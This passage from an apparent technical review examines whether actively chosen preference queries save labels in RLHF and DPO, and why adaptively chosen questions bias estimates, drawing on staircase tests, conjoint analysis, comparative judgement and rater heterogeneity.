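That suggestion rests on only three runs per method, so one collapse is enough to reverse the comparison. For the safety-focused judge, the average and spread are about what one collapse in three runs would produce. Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar pattern on harmlessness with the weakest judge, losing 11.5 points after random pairs and 0.9 after active selection. But on general instructions, the same model with the same judge gained 1.1 points after random pairs and lost 9.4 after active selection. Gemma-2B itself lost more than 9 points under both methods on that task when a stronger reward model was the judge.

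### The strongest results in favour

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the largest saving in labels. Their method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the results of training on 200,000. They say earlier papers had found gains of two to five times. The policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated the raters.

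For each prompt, the current policy generated 16 replies. A reward model with 100 slightly different output networks predicted the winner of every pair, and the system selected for labeling the pair on which the predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues used the same approach with a much smaller ensemble. The extra networks increased the number of parameters by less than 5%.

The tenfold figure combines the effect of selection with the effects of other changes. The 200,000-label comparison was with offline training, in which all the replies came from the starting policy. The new method also updated the policy continuously and added a small constant to each update, without which online training eventually deteriorated. A fairer test of selection is a comparison with the team's online method, which asked about a random pair from the 16 replies. The team concludes that online learning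 and uncertainty-guided selection each bring very large gains.

They also project that one million labels would give the same results as a billion, a thousandfold saving. This projection extends a fitted curve for offline training to 5,000 times the 200,000 labels they had, so it is much weaker evidence than the tenfold result.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* found that two new rules, which selected pairs of replies with large predicted quality gaps, did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000. The candidate replies came from 30 models in 12 families, and a language model judged the selected pairs. The researchers then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset. On the full datasets, the average gain across four benchmarks was 0.127 and 0.120 for the new rules, 0.046 for random selection, and 0.016 for a rule that selected only for uncertainty.

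However, a rule that didn't adapt did slightly better than the new ones. It always paired a reply from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model and treated the large model's reply as better. This required no judgments, and the average gain was 0.137. For DPO on ordinary tasks, the benefit therefore seems to come from clear quality differences, which a developer can sometimes arrange without collecting judgments. The fixed rule did badly when its pairs were used to train a reward model, with a gain of 0.100 on a reward-model benchmark, compared with 0.278 for random pairs and 0.339 for the better of the new rules. It also lost much of its advantage with training methods other than DPO.

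Shen and colleagues also found evidence that selection helps when training reward models. They compared eight selection rules on outputs from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, using existing reward models as raters. Reward models trained on questions chosen by D-optimal design, or by a variant that takes earlier queries into account, ranked new replies more accurately and gave more stable results than those trained using the other rules. Both rules worked better with small batches and frequent retraining. But the candidates came from a fixed collection of replies, so the test doesn't show what happens when the policy changes in response to the reward model.

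### Why the results differ

Oh and colleagues argue that they got a negative result because modern pretrained models are strong enough to write reasonable and varied replies, so random pairs are already informative enough. This can't be the whole explanation, because Asghari and colleagues also started from a pretrained model and drew all their candidates from the current policy, yet found that selection helped.

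The choice of rule probably matters more. Before the first DPO update, the policy matches the reference policy, so every implicit margin is zero and the rule Oh and colleagues tested can't rank the pairs. Later it favours pairs with large margins in either direction. DPO weights each pair by the probability that the policy's scores gave to the rejected answer winning. The weight is 0.5 if the scores are tied, but only 0.05 if they gave the judge's choice a 95% chance of winning. Most labels therefore go to pairs that barely change the policy, unless its scores often favour the wrong answer with high confidence. This follows from the formula, but Oh and colleagues did not test it as an explanation.

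The large gaps in *ActiveUltraFeedback* don't have this drawback. A separate reward model predicted them, and DPO training started afterwards from a fresh model. That model's implicit margins were zero, so every pair began with the same weight and a clear quality gap made the label more reliable. The candidates also varied more in quality because they came from 30 models of very different sizes instead of one policy.

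Choosing uncertain pairs worked well for Asghari and colleagues but badly in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, probably because they used the answers differently. Asghari and colleagues asked about uncertain pairs to improve a separate reward model. They then trained the policy mainly on other pairs, made up of the replies that the reward model scored highest and lowest, which required no further labels. In DPO, the same pair has to both provide information about preferences and give the policy a clear example to follow. The results in *ActiveUltraFeedback* fit this explanation, since its uncertainty rule did worse than random selection for DPO but about as well as random selection for reward models.

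If this explanation is right, a developer who trains a separate reward model has good reason to ask about pairs that are uncertain or informative. One who uses DPO would do better to look for pairs with a clear gap in quality, and may not need an adaptive rule to find them. The explanation remains tentative because no experiment has varied the training method, the selection rule and the source of the candidates together.

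It is harder to say how many human labels selection would save, because nearly all of these comparisons used simulated answers. Zhao and Jun also used existing preference datasets, but those answers had already been collected. Asghari and colleagues' simulated raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the system fits that same model to their answers. They also don't get tired or take longer on difficult pairs. In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, answers from real people were typically between half as useful and just as useful as simulated ones, but the researchers tested random queries only with simulated answers.

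## Why are estimates from adaptively chosen questions biased even when answers are honest?

An adaptive test can give the wrong result on average even when people answer every question truthfully and neither tire nor remember earlier questions. Each answer is partly due to chance, and the test uses the answers to choose what to ask next. Chance errors in opposite directions therefore lead to different questions, so they no longer average out.

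### A test with one or two trials

Suppose an observer sees a faint spot of light with probability p. An experimenter who shows it once estimates p as 1 after a "yes" and 0 after a "no". Each estimate is crude, but the average over many tests is p, so the method is unbiased. The same is true if the experimenter always shows the spot twice and takes the proportion of "yes" answers.

Now suppose that the experimenter shows the spot a second time only after a "yes":

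| Answers | Probability | Estimate of p |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | p² | 1 |
| Yes, no | p(1−p) | 0.5 |
| No | 1−p | 0 |

Multiplying each estimate by its probability and adding up gives the average estimate:

$$p^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{2} = p - \frac{p(1-p)}{2}$$

Suppose a person answers "yes" with probability p = 0.6 each time, and the system repeats the question only after a "yes". The share of "yes" answers then averages 0.48, because a second answer can lower a high first estimate, but a low first estimate is never revised. If the system instead repeats the question only after a "no", the average is 0.72.

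Scoring the answers differently doesn't solve the problem. The only scoring that is right on average for every p counts "yes, no" as 1, the same as "yes, yes". The experimenter would have to ignore the second answer and conclude that an observer who has just missed the spot always sees it.

More generally, let r₁ be the chance of a second trial after a "yes" and r₀ the chance of one after a "no". The average estimate is then

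$$p - (r_1 - r_0)\,\frac{p(1-p)}{2}$$

which equals p only if a second trial is equally likely after either answer (or if p is 0 or 1, so that luck plays no part).

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proved a similar result for rules that collect more data on whichever options have done well so far, as some clinical trials do. Under these rules, the average result for each option underestimates its true mean, unless the amount of data on that option doesn't depend on its own results. An option with lucky early results gets more data, which brings its average back down, while an option with unlucky early results gets less, so its average tends to stay too low.

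Their smallest example has two options and three trials. The experimenter tries each option once and then retries the better one, choosing option 1 if they tie. If both options truly succeed 60% of the time, the average estimates are 52.8% for option 1 and 55.2% for option 2, as the formula above predicts. Option 1 always gets a second trial after a success, but after a failure it gets one only if option 2 has also failed, which happens 40% of the time. For option 1, r₁ − r₀ is therefore 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which makes the average estimate 7.2 percentage points too low.

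### Why staircases make curves look too steep

A staircase returns to some stimulus levels more often after one answer than after the other. At a level well below the threshold, the observer usually says "no", so the stimulus gets stronger and the staircase goes back to testing levels near the threshold. After a lucky "yes", the stimulus gets even weaker. The observer will probably miss it, and the staircase soon climbs back to the original level and tests it again.

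At this level, a "yes" is more likely than a "no" to lead to a retest, so the estimated chance of a "yes" is too low. Above the threshold the reverse happens, and the estimate is too high. The fitted curve is therefore too steep, although its midpoint, the threshold, is about right.

Earlier answers also determine which levels the staircase never reaches. Suppose that a test has two trials and starts at level L, and that the next level down is L−1. If the observer misses the first stimulus, the staircase goes up and the test ends without a trial at L−1. The experimenter still needs a value for that level to draw the curve. Since a weaker stimulus shouldn't be easier to see than a stronger one, and the estimate at L is 0, the estimate at L−1 has to be 0 as well. On average it is

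$$p(L)\,p(L-1)$$

which is always below the true value p(L−1) unless the observer is certain to see the stimulus at L. If the true chances are 50% at L and 30% at L−1, the average estimate for L−1 is only 15%.

Simulations show how large the combined error gets in tests of realistic length. In one set, with 10,000 simulated staircases per setting, the steps were either a quarter or an eighth of the distance over which the observer goes from 20% to 80% "yes" answers. After 100 trials, the median fitted slope was about 10% too steep with the larger steps and about 20% too steep with the smaller ones. After 50 trials with the smaller steps, a quarter of the fitted slopes were more than twice the true value.

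The error also appears when the only assumption about the curve is that it never falls as the stimulus gets stronger. An exact calculation covering every possible sequence of answers, for tests of up to 30 trials, gave curves that were too steep. At one stimulus level where the true chance of a "yes" was 20%, the average estimate after ten trials was 8%.

With a constant step size, the error shrank as the test got longer, because the staircase kept returning to levels far from the threshold. When the steps got smaller during the test, as they do in many experiments, the estimated curve was about twice as steep as the true one after 10, 20 and 30 trials. The calculation stopped at 30 trials, so whether the error would fade in a longer test is unknown.

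Estimates from a staircase are biased because the experimenter uses the same answers to choose the next level and to estimate the curve. In a control that separates these two uses, the experimenter tests each level twice in a row, uses the first answer to decide where the staircase goes next, and uses only the second to estimate the curve. The bias disappears, although the trials are just as concentrated around the threshold as before. The uneven spread of trials therefore does not cause the bias, even though it leaves few answers in the parts of the curve that reveal its slope.

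At the level just below the threshold, the true chance of a "yes" was 33%. With ten trials, the ordinary analysis gave an average of 23%, while the second answers gave an average between 30% and 36%, depending on how the experimenter fills in levels the test never reached. The bias therefore comes from the link between an answer and the placement of later trials. Sparse data far from the threshold make the slope uncertain, but they don't by themselves make it too steep.

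Leek and colleagues, whose simulations also found slopes that were too steep in short tests, measured how the error depends on the task. The table shows the true slope that corresponds to a fitted slope of 1 when the staircase aims for 71% correct answers:

| Trials | Two options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 200 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

A fitted slope of 1 after 50 two-option trials was about 75% too steep. Tests this short also gave similar estimates for a wide range of steep curves. An experimenter who kept getting the same slope might think the measurement was reliable, even though the test could not be used to tell those curves apart.

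These figures leave out tests that produced an infinitely steep curve, which Leek and colleagues replaced with new tests. The researchers also point out that small samples can produce such curves without any adaptive rule. Small samples may therefore cause some of the error in short tests, in addition to the error that arises because later trials depend on earlier answers.

### Choosing the pair that looks closest

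Marketing researchers have found a related bias in conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each feature of a product matters to buyers. Each feature has a weight, and a product's value is the sum of its features' weights. In a widely used adaptive version, a person sees two products and rates numerically how much better one is than the other. The software updates its estimates of the weights and then looks for a new pair with nearly equal estimated values. Hauser and Toubia (2005) argue in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* that this rule makes the estimated weights too large, and that it exaggerates small weights proportionally more than large ones.

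They start with a product that has only two possible features. Suppose that feature 1 is worth 3 and feature 2 is worth 2. The closest pair is a product with only feature 1 against a product with only feature 2, so the software asks about that first. The correct answer is that feature 1 is better by 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the person's answer is off by 2, and is equally likely to be too high or too low:

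- If the answer is 3, feature 2 looks like the smaller one, so the closest remaining question is how much feature 2 is worth on its own. The answer is 2 on average. Adding the first answer gives an estimate of 5 for feature 1.
- If the answer is −1, feature 1 looks like the smaller one, and the software asks about that instead. The answer is 3 on average, which gives an estimate of 4 for feature 2.

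Averaging over the two cases gives 4 for feature 1 and 3 for feature 2. Both are too high by 1, an error of 33% for feature 1 and 50% for feature 2. If the software had asked about feature 2 next whatever the first answer, both estimates would have been right on average.

The proof in Hauser and Toubia's *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix* works for any random error that averages zero. The expected bias is the same amount for both features, so it is a larger fraction of the smaller weight. (The last line of the proof has this the wrong way round, but the algebra above it is clear.)

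When there are more features, Hauser and Toubia explain the bias as a winner's curse. In an auction where nobody knows exactly what the item is worth, the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated its value most, and so tends to pay too much. Similarly, conjoint analysis software searches many possible pairs for the one with the smallest predicted difference. Some pairs look close only because of errors in earlier answers, so the chosen pair is, on average, less evenly matched than it appears. The person's answer therefore tends to show a larger difference than predicted, and the software often responds by raising the weights.

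Hauser and Toubia could not prove this in general, so they tested it with simulations. In the main one, 1,000 simulated people answered questions about products with ten features, each with a weight between 0 and 100. Their answers were unbiased but included random errors. The estimated weights were too high by 4.21 on average when the software looked for close pairs, compared with an average error of 0.11 when it ignored closeness.

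The explanation also predicts which questions cause the bias. A surprisingly large answer raises the sum of the weights if the better product has more of the features that differ, but barely changes it if the two products have equally many. When the researchers allowed only these balanced questions, the bias disappeared. They also found that the bias grew over roughly the first 20 questions and then levelled off, so asking a few more would not have fixed it.

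Their last test resembles the control with the repeated stimulus. They kept the questions the adaptive rule had chosen but generated new random errors for the answers. These new errors had not affected the choice of questions, and the bias was no longer statistically significant.

The evidence from people is weaker. In an earlier experiment on laptop bags, which assigned people to groups at random, 80 people answered adaptive questions and 88 answered a fixed set. The adaptive group's weights were about 40% larger on average, but the difference varied widely by feature. The weight for the size of the bag was more than five times as large, while three of the ten features had lower weights. Small weights were not significantly more inflated than large ones.

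The winner's curse probably doesn't account for the whole 40%, because Hauser and Toubia's simulations suggest a bias of only about 12% to 18%. Some of the rest may come from chance differences in taste, since the groups contained different people. People may also stretch their answers to use more of the scale when every pair is close, as other marketing researchers had suggested. Unlike the winner's curse, stretching would change the answers themselves.

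Hauser and Toubia call the effects modest in most cases. They note that the bias is of the same order as the random error in people's answers, which was about 21% of total value. They expect it to matter only for decisions that depend on precise weights. In a reply, Liu, Otter and Allenby dispute whether the analysis needs to account for how the software chose its questions.

Pooling people's answers can reverse the bias. Hauser and Toubia simulated people with different tastes and fitted one set of weights to everyone's answers. The weights were 41% too low, and the smallest ones had the largest percentage error. Because the software adapted to each person separately, it tended to ask about a feature when it mattered little to that person, and those answers were then used to estimate the feature's weight for everyone.

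### Does the bias also affect simple choices?

The conjoint results come from graded answers, whereas reward models usually learn from simple choices. Hauser and Toubia tested one adaptive method for choice questions and found no sign that it inflated small weights more than large ones. However, they normalised the weights before comparing them, so the test probably could not have detected inflation that affected all weights equally.

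School assessment provides a closer comparison. In comparative judgement, examiners pick the better of two essays or portfolios, and a computer fits a Bradley-Terry score to each piece of work. The adaptive version mostly pairs work of similar quality. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes a system that began with a few rounds of a Swiss tournament, which pairs pieces with the same number of wins. It then aimed for pairs in which one piece had about two-to-one odds of winning. Such a pair gives roughly 90% of the information of an evenly matched pair and is easier for examiners to judge.

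Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing could make meaningless scores look reliable. The usual measure of reliability estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences in quality. When choices are random, the correct value is zero, but adaptive pairing could produce values above 0.8. Kimbell recounts that the company that ran the system investigated the criticism and changed its algorithm.

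The scores are too far apart, which makes them look reliable. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, explain how this happens. When two strong essays are compared, one has to win, and the winner gets a very high score for beating a strong rival. Many more comparisons between the two would show that they were nearly equal, but most assessments include too few. Random pairing can also produce misleading results like this, but adaptive pairing does so more often.

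The effect appears in examiners' real choices. In one exercise, 18 examiners compared 150 English exam essays in adaptively chosen pairs, with about 14 comparisons per essay. Other exercises used random pairs of the same essays, or every possible pair from 20 of them. The uncorrected scores from the adaptive exercise had a standard deviation of 4.60, compared with 1.52 when Hamilton and Tawn combined the data from all the exercises. An essay one standard deviation above average would beat an average essay 82% of the time on the combined scale and 99% of the time on the adaptive scale.

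Differences between groups of examiners could explain part of the gap, but simulations with known true scores gave the same pattern. Each simulation had 100 items, whose true scores had a standard deviation of 2, and 20 comparisons per item. With random pairs, all four correction methods that Hamilton and Tawn tried kept the bias small. With Swiss pairing, every method scored weak items too low and strong items too high, and only one kept the overall spread about right.

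The adaptive essay scores were still informative. Their apparent reliability in the original analysis was 0.97, which fell to 0.84 after an adjustment for the stretched scale, compared with 0.72 for random pairs. Adaptive pairing may therefore have ordered the essays more reliably while greatly exaggerating the distances between them.

### What would follow for a reward model

Exaggerated distances may not matter much to an exam board that only needs a ranking, but they matter in feedback training because the size of a reward difference affects how far the policy moves. The claims below about reward models are inferences from the results above and the training formula.

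Suppose that adaptive queries make every reward difference too large by a factor c. The training objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[c\,r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = c\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

so the policy ends up where it would have with the correct rewards and a drift penalty of β/c. An exaggeration of 20% has the same effect as cutting the penalty by a sixth. If β is 0.5 and one output is truly better than another by 1, training should multiply the odds of producing the better output by about 7.4. With a difference of 1.2, it multiplies them by about 11.

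In DPO, which fits the policy directly to people's choices, an exaggerated difference means that the policy has already moved too far.

A developer who picks β by trying several values and looking at the resulting policies would offset a uniform exaggeration by choosing a higher β. Uneven exaggeration is harder to offset because no single β can restore the balance between different qualities of an output. If the bias from conjoint analysis carried over, minor considerations such as tone would gain weight relative to major ones such as accuracy.

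The shift in relative weights would probably be small. In one of Hauser and Toubia's simulations, a weight of 10 was estimated as 11.8 and a weight of 100 as 111.6, so the ratio between them fell from 10 to about 9.5. This result also depends on graded answers. The case for a change in relative weights is therefore weaker than the case for general exaggeration, which has also appeared in Bradley-Terry scores fitted to people's choices.

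The risk should be greatest for rules that select near-ties, such as the one Zhao and Jun propose, because they resemble the rules behind the conjoint and essay results. If the system instead chooses pairs with moderate differences, as Shen and colleagues recommend, its choices still depend on earlier answers, because it uses those answers to estimate the differences.

Even without a selection rule, the questions depend somewhat on earlier answers, because the policy produces more of what raters have liked. If a style of reply loses its first few comparisons by bad luck, the policy will use it less, and raters will have fewer chances to correct the mistake. A style that wins by luck will keep appearing, so later comparisons will correct the overestimate. Abandoned styles would therefore look worse than they are. Nie and colleagues studied a similar situation. In their simulations, a rule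 that gave extra trials to options with little data soon estimated the best option accurately, but the estimates for the others could stay too low for a long time.

Several features of reward models could make these effects smaller than in the essay study. Each essay had its own score, estimated from only about 14 comparisons, whereas a reward model uses the same parameters for all outputs, so comparing one pair also provides information about others. Developers often collect answers in large batches, and an answer can't affect which other questions are in its batch. Common safeguards against overfitting, such as stopping training early, also tend to shrink reward differences. But a reward model can have billions of parameters, and raters usually judge each pair only once or a few times, so the bias may not be negligible even with many comparisons.

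Training can also make errors in the scores more harmful. As Liu and colleagues explain, a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons it has seen and still mislead the policy, because training searches for the outputs with the highest scores. The model has overrated a disproportionate share of those outputs. This is another winner's curse, and it would occur even if the developer had chosen every query at random.

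No published experiment seems to measure the slope bias or the winner's curse in query selection directly in a reward model. Liu and colleagues describe methods for quantifying uncertainty as "largely open" when comparisons are adaptive, prompts are uneven and raters differ. Experiments on selection rules mostly measured how well a reward model ranked new replies or how good the trained policy was. Ranking accuracy would not reveal the problem, because a model can rank replies perfectly even if the gaps between their estimated rewards are all three times too large. A direct test would fit one reward model to adaptively chosen pairs and another to random pairs, then compare their reward differences with the true ones. Researchers who use simulated raters already know the true differences, so they could run this test without collecting new human answers.

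## When can the way questions were chosen be ignored?

The simplest way to analyse answers to adaptively chosen questions is to fit the model as if someone had written all the questions in advance. Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007) defend this approach in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, a reply to Hauser and Toubia, who had found that a common adaptive method of choosing questions makes the small weights of product features look too large relative to the big ones. Their argument holds only under conditions that some common training practices violate.

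### The likelihood argument

The likelihood is the probability a model gives to the recorded data, as a function of the model's unknown parameters. The usual way to fit a reward model is to pick the parameter values that maximize the likelihood. Bayesian methods combine the likelihood with a prior distribution.

Write θ for the parameters that describe people's preferences, x_t for question number t and y_t for its answer. The probability of the whole record is a product of answer terms P and selection terms Q:

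$$P(\text{data}\mid\theta)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t\mid x_t,\theta)\;Q(x_t\mid x_1,y_1,\dots,x_{t-1},y_{t-1})$$

An answer term is the chance of the answer, given the question and the person's preferences. A selection term is the chance that the rule would ask this question, given the record so far. Preferences influence the choice of question only through earlier answers, which are already in the record, so the selection terms don't depend on the preferences being estimated. They therefore multiply the likelihood by a constant, which doesn't move its peak, so an analyst who leaves them out gets the same estimate.

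In the earlier test, an observer sees a faint spot with probability p and gets a second showing only after a "yes". The record "yes, no" has probability p × 1 × (1−p), where the 1 is the probability of a second showing after a "yes". If the experimenter had planned two showings from the start, the record would have had probability p(1−p), which is the same function of p.

The rule for choosing questions may also use the model's current estimates, because a computer calculates those from the record, as Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020) point out in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*. It may also involve random draws. By the same reasoning, the policy in feedback training can write the outputs that people compare. Its current state follows from its starting state, the recorded answers and some random numbers, so its influence on the questions does not by itself invalidate the usual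 fit.

### Biased on average, yet consistent

This is consistent with the finding that adaptive tests give biased estimates. The likelihood argument concerns the best estimate from one record, while bias is the average error over all the records a test might produce, which depend on how its questions are chosen. For example, the adaptive test of the faint spot never produces the record "no, yes", but a test with two planned showings could.

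With one person and p = 0.6, the average estimate was 0.48. Now let several people with the same p take the test, and divide all their "yes" answers by all the questions. The average estimate is 0.544 with two people and about 0.59 with ten. Each person contributes p + p² "yes" answers and 1 + p questions on average, so with many people the estimate approaches

$$\frac{p+p^2}{1+p}=p$$

The answers have to be combined before the estimate is made. Averaging a separate estimate from each of a thousand people would still give about 0.48.

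A simulation by Liu, Otter and Allenby shows the same mistake. It appears in a companion paper in the 2008 conference proceedings of Sawtooth Software, which makes adaptive survey software. Each simulated person answered three questions about two features with true weights of 1 and 2, and the third question depended on the first two answers. The researchers fitted weights to each person separately and averaged them over 1,000 identical people. Over 1,000 repetitions, the averages were 1.198 and 2.406. Adding people would not have corrected this, but a single fit to everyone's answers would have approached the true weights.

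Liu, Otter and Allenby present the dispute as a matter of statistical philosophy. A Bayesian reasons from the data in hand and need not consider how an estimate would behave over hypothetical repetitions, as a classical statistician would. This difference matters less for feedback training than it seems, because a developer usually fits one model to a large number of answers, and classical statisticians also value consistency.

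Mathematical results on adaptive exams support this. In *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models*, Chang and Ying (2009) study a model in which the chance of a correct answer is a logistic function of the examinee's ability minus the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the question as the examinee's opponent. The computer sets each question's difficulty equal to its current estimate of the examinee's ability. They prove that the estimate converges to the true ability and that its variance after n questions is about 4/n when n is large, the same as if every question's difficulty had equaled the true ability.

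The way questions were chosen can matter for margins of error even when it can be ignored for the estimate. *Sequential Design for Computerized Adaptive Testing that Allows for Response Revision* (2015) shows that, in its setting, the estimate converges under any rule for choosing questions. But its proof that the errors follow a normal distribution, which ordinary margins of error assume, requires choosing questions by the rule that maximises information. For online learning from preferences, *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (2025) obtains normally distributed errors with a method that makes some of its early choices at random. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* lists extending such results to online reinforcement learning in general as future research.

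### What the argument requires

An analyst can ignore how the questions were chosen, and still approach the right answer, if all of these conditions hold:

- The selection uses only recorded information. A rater who skips pairs on topics they dislike breaks this condition, because their taste affects the questions without appearing in the record. Danaf and colleagues give the example of a travel survey that can offer car journeys only to people with access to a car. Having a car already reflects a liking for cars.
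- The analysis includes all the data that the selection used. Dropping a warm-up questionnaire that determined the later questions breaks this condition.
- The first questions do not depend on the person. They do if an earlier survey, whose answers are now lost, determined where this one starts.
- The model of how people answer is right, including how they differ and how they change. Learning and tiredness can break this condition if the model leaves them out.
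- The questions stay varied enough to keep providing information about every parameter.

Chang and Ying give an example that breaks the last condition. Suppose each question distinguishes less sharply between strong and weak examinees than the one before, with slopes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Question t then provides at most 1/(4t²) of information. The total never exceeds about 0.41, however long the test is, so the standard error can't fall below about 1.6.

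The ability estimate can also stay wrong if the questions get sharper too quickly. In another of their examples, the slope grows with the cube of the question number, and an unlucky start leaves the estimate far too low. The later questions then distinguish only between examinees very close to that estimate. The examinee answers them all correctly, but each answer barely raises the estimate, which can stay more than 1 below the true ability forever.

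### When raters differ

Differences between raters can turn a small-sample bias into a permanent one. Suppose that half of all raters say "yes" to a question with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, so that the true average is 0.5. The system asks a rater a second time only after a "yes", and each answer is an independent draw from that rater's probability. With 100 raters, the expected results are:

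| Answers | Raters |
|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 41 |
| Yes, no | 9 |
| No | 50 |

Of the 50 second answers, 41 (82%) are "yes", because most of the people who get a second question belong to the group that usually says "yes". Pooling all the answers as though they came from one rater gives 91 "yes" answers out of 150, or 60.7%. Adding raters reduces the random error in this figure but not its bias. If the system had instead repeated the question only after a "no", the same people with the same opinions would have produced a pooled figure of 39.3%.

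The pooled figure would have been consistent if the raters had been identical. The selection rule is the same whether or not raters differ, and it uses only recorded answers. The inconsistency comes from the model of how people answer, which treats a rater's second answer as unrelated to the first.

A model that allows for two equal groups, with unknown probabilities a and b, gets the right result from the same data. It has to match the 50% of raters who said "yes" first and the 41% who said "yes" twice:

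$$\frac{a+b}{2}=0.5,\qquad \frac{a^2+b^2}{2}=0.41$$

The solution is 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5. But to find it, the analyst needs the first answers and a record of which answers came from the same person. With only the second answers, the analyst couldn't distinguish these raters from a group in which everyone says "yes" 82% of the time.

Danaf and colleagues found the same problem in a larger simulation of 10,000 people with different tastes, each of whom was given 16 menus. Every menu offered three monthly transport plans and the option of buying none. The first two menus were random. For each later menu, the system estimated the person's tastes from their earlier choices and showed the three plans, out of ten candidates, that it predicted they would like most.

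The researchers then fitted a model that allowed for differences in taste, once with all the menus and once without the two random ones. The table shows the model's estimates of how much access to public transport was worth to people on average. The true value was $100 a month.

| Last menu included | All menus | Without the first two |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $96.0 | $191.1 |
| 4 | $96.4 | $133.1 |
| 8 | $98.3 | $104.1 |
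| 16 | $98.5 | $100.1 |

The third menu showed many plans with public transport to people whose first two choices suggested that they liked it. When the model was fitted without those choices, it treated these people as typical and overestimated how much people in general liked public transport.

The error shrank as the data grew, because the remaining menus accounted for more of how the system had chosen the later ones. It did not vanish for every quantity. With all 14 remaining menus, the model still estimated the general appeal of buying any plan at about minus $42, when the true average was minus $50. Errors also shrank with more menus under a different rule, which recommended plans similar to the last one chosen. Danaf and colleagues caution that they haven't proved that this will happen elsewhere, and that an analyst with real data can't know how many menus are enough.

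Their warning against discarding data applies mainly when people differ in ways that the model has to infer. If everyone had the same preferences, the first two menus would give no information about who was seeing the third, and dropping them would only make the estimates less precise. Consistent with this, an earlier study they review, of an adaptive travel survey, found significant bias when researchers fitted one model to many respondents, but not when they fitted a separate model to each respondent.

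### Which training practices break the conditions

A developer who refits the reward model only on recent batches discards earlier answers that helped shape the current policy, and therefore the current questions. This should do the most harm in a personalised assistant. A user's early choices determine what the assistant shows them later, so a model of all users fitted only to last month's choices would resemble the simulation without its first two menus. The risk is smaller when the developer assigns each pair to a random member of a large group of raters, because a rater's tastes then have little influence on which pairs they see.

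The closest experiment in feedback training is in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), which ran four rounds of training on a small language model and used a larger reward model in place of human raters. Fitting each new reward model to the answers from all rounds worked best. Most of the advantage seems to come from having more data, since a single round's worth of answers sampled from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest round alone. But one simulated rater gave all the answers, so the experiment could not have detected a bias caused by differences between raters.

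Filtering is riskier when it depends on the rater's answer, because it can then cause bias even if all raters are identical. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that most types of task in open preference datasets contain a noticeable share of pairs for which a separate reward model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. It recommends filtering by reward to remove noisy examples. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) includes a comparison method that drops the 5% or 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit reward margins in DPO, which are the pairs where the policy's implicit reward least favors the response the rater chose.

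Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer reply A to reply B. The Bradley-Terry gap is 0.85 in A's favour. If the policy already favours A, a filter that removes the ten lowest margins will remove ten votes for B. A then has 70 of the 90 remaining votes, and the estimated gap rises to 1.25. If the policy wrongly favours B, the filter removes ten votes for A, and the gap falls to 0.69. With that same policy, a stricter filter that kept only the votes agreeing with it would leave 30 votes for B and none for A.

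Some of the removed votes may be the careless mistakes that the filter is meant to remove, but the filter can't distinguish these from real minority opinions or from corrections that the policy needs. Filtering by something fixed before anyone answers, such as the language of the prompt, avoids this problem but may leave the reward model less accurate on the excluded prompts.

Reward modelling normally pools raters' answers as if they all came from one person, which is harmful when a rater's answers affect what that rater sees next. This happens in conversations because, as Lambert notes, they normally continue from the reply the rater chose. A rater who likes jokes will pick the joking reply and is then likely to see more jokes in later turns. People who enjoy jokes therefore see most of the joking replies, and a pooled model will overestimate how much the average rater likes jokes.

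In the example with two groups, sending the second question to a different, randomly chosen rater would bring the pooled figure back to 50%. A similar problem can arise without an adaptive rule when raters write their own prompts, because people who care about poetry will supply most of the judgments on poems.

A developer can instead model the differences between raters, but this makes the estimated rewards less certain, because more unknowns have to be estimated from the same answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives the term this adds to the variance of each estimated reward.

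Finally, the questions can become less varied because the policy's outputs become nearly alike. If the replies differ less and less in formality, for instance, comparisons between them provide less and less information about how much raters value formality. Suppose that raters judge 1,000 pairs in each round, and that the difference in formality within a pair is 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. The standard error of the weight on formality is at least 0.063 after the first round, and it can't fall below 0.049 however many rounds follow. This does little harm if the first round measured the weight well enough, but if it didn't, later rounds can't add much precision.

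In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, policies that continued training from the previous round's policy produced less varied outputs, and their average score from the simulated rater never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most robust approach. The researchers attribute the poor scores to the loss of variety during prolonged training, but did not test whether less informative comparisons also contributed.

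If the replies in every pair are equally formal, the comparisons provide no information about how raters value formality. Liu, Shi and Sun point out more generally that pairwise choices can reveal only those parameters that affect the difference between two rewards. If the policy later produces an unusually informal reply, the reward model will still score it, but the effect of informality on that score will come from the model's starting weights and the way it generalises.

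## What is learned when the model of human preference is wrong?

The case for ignoring how the questions were chosen depends on the fitted model correctly describing how people answer. A misspecified model can't match all the answer rates, so the fit is a compromise that gives the most weight to the questions asked most often. Two developers who ask the same people about different pairs can therefore learn different objectives, however many answers they collect.

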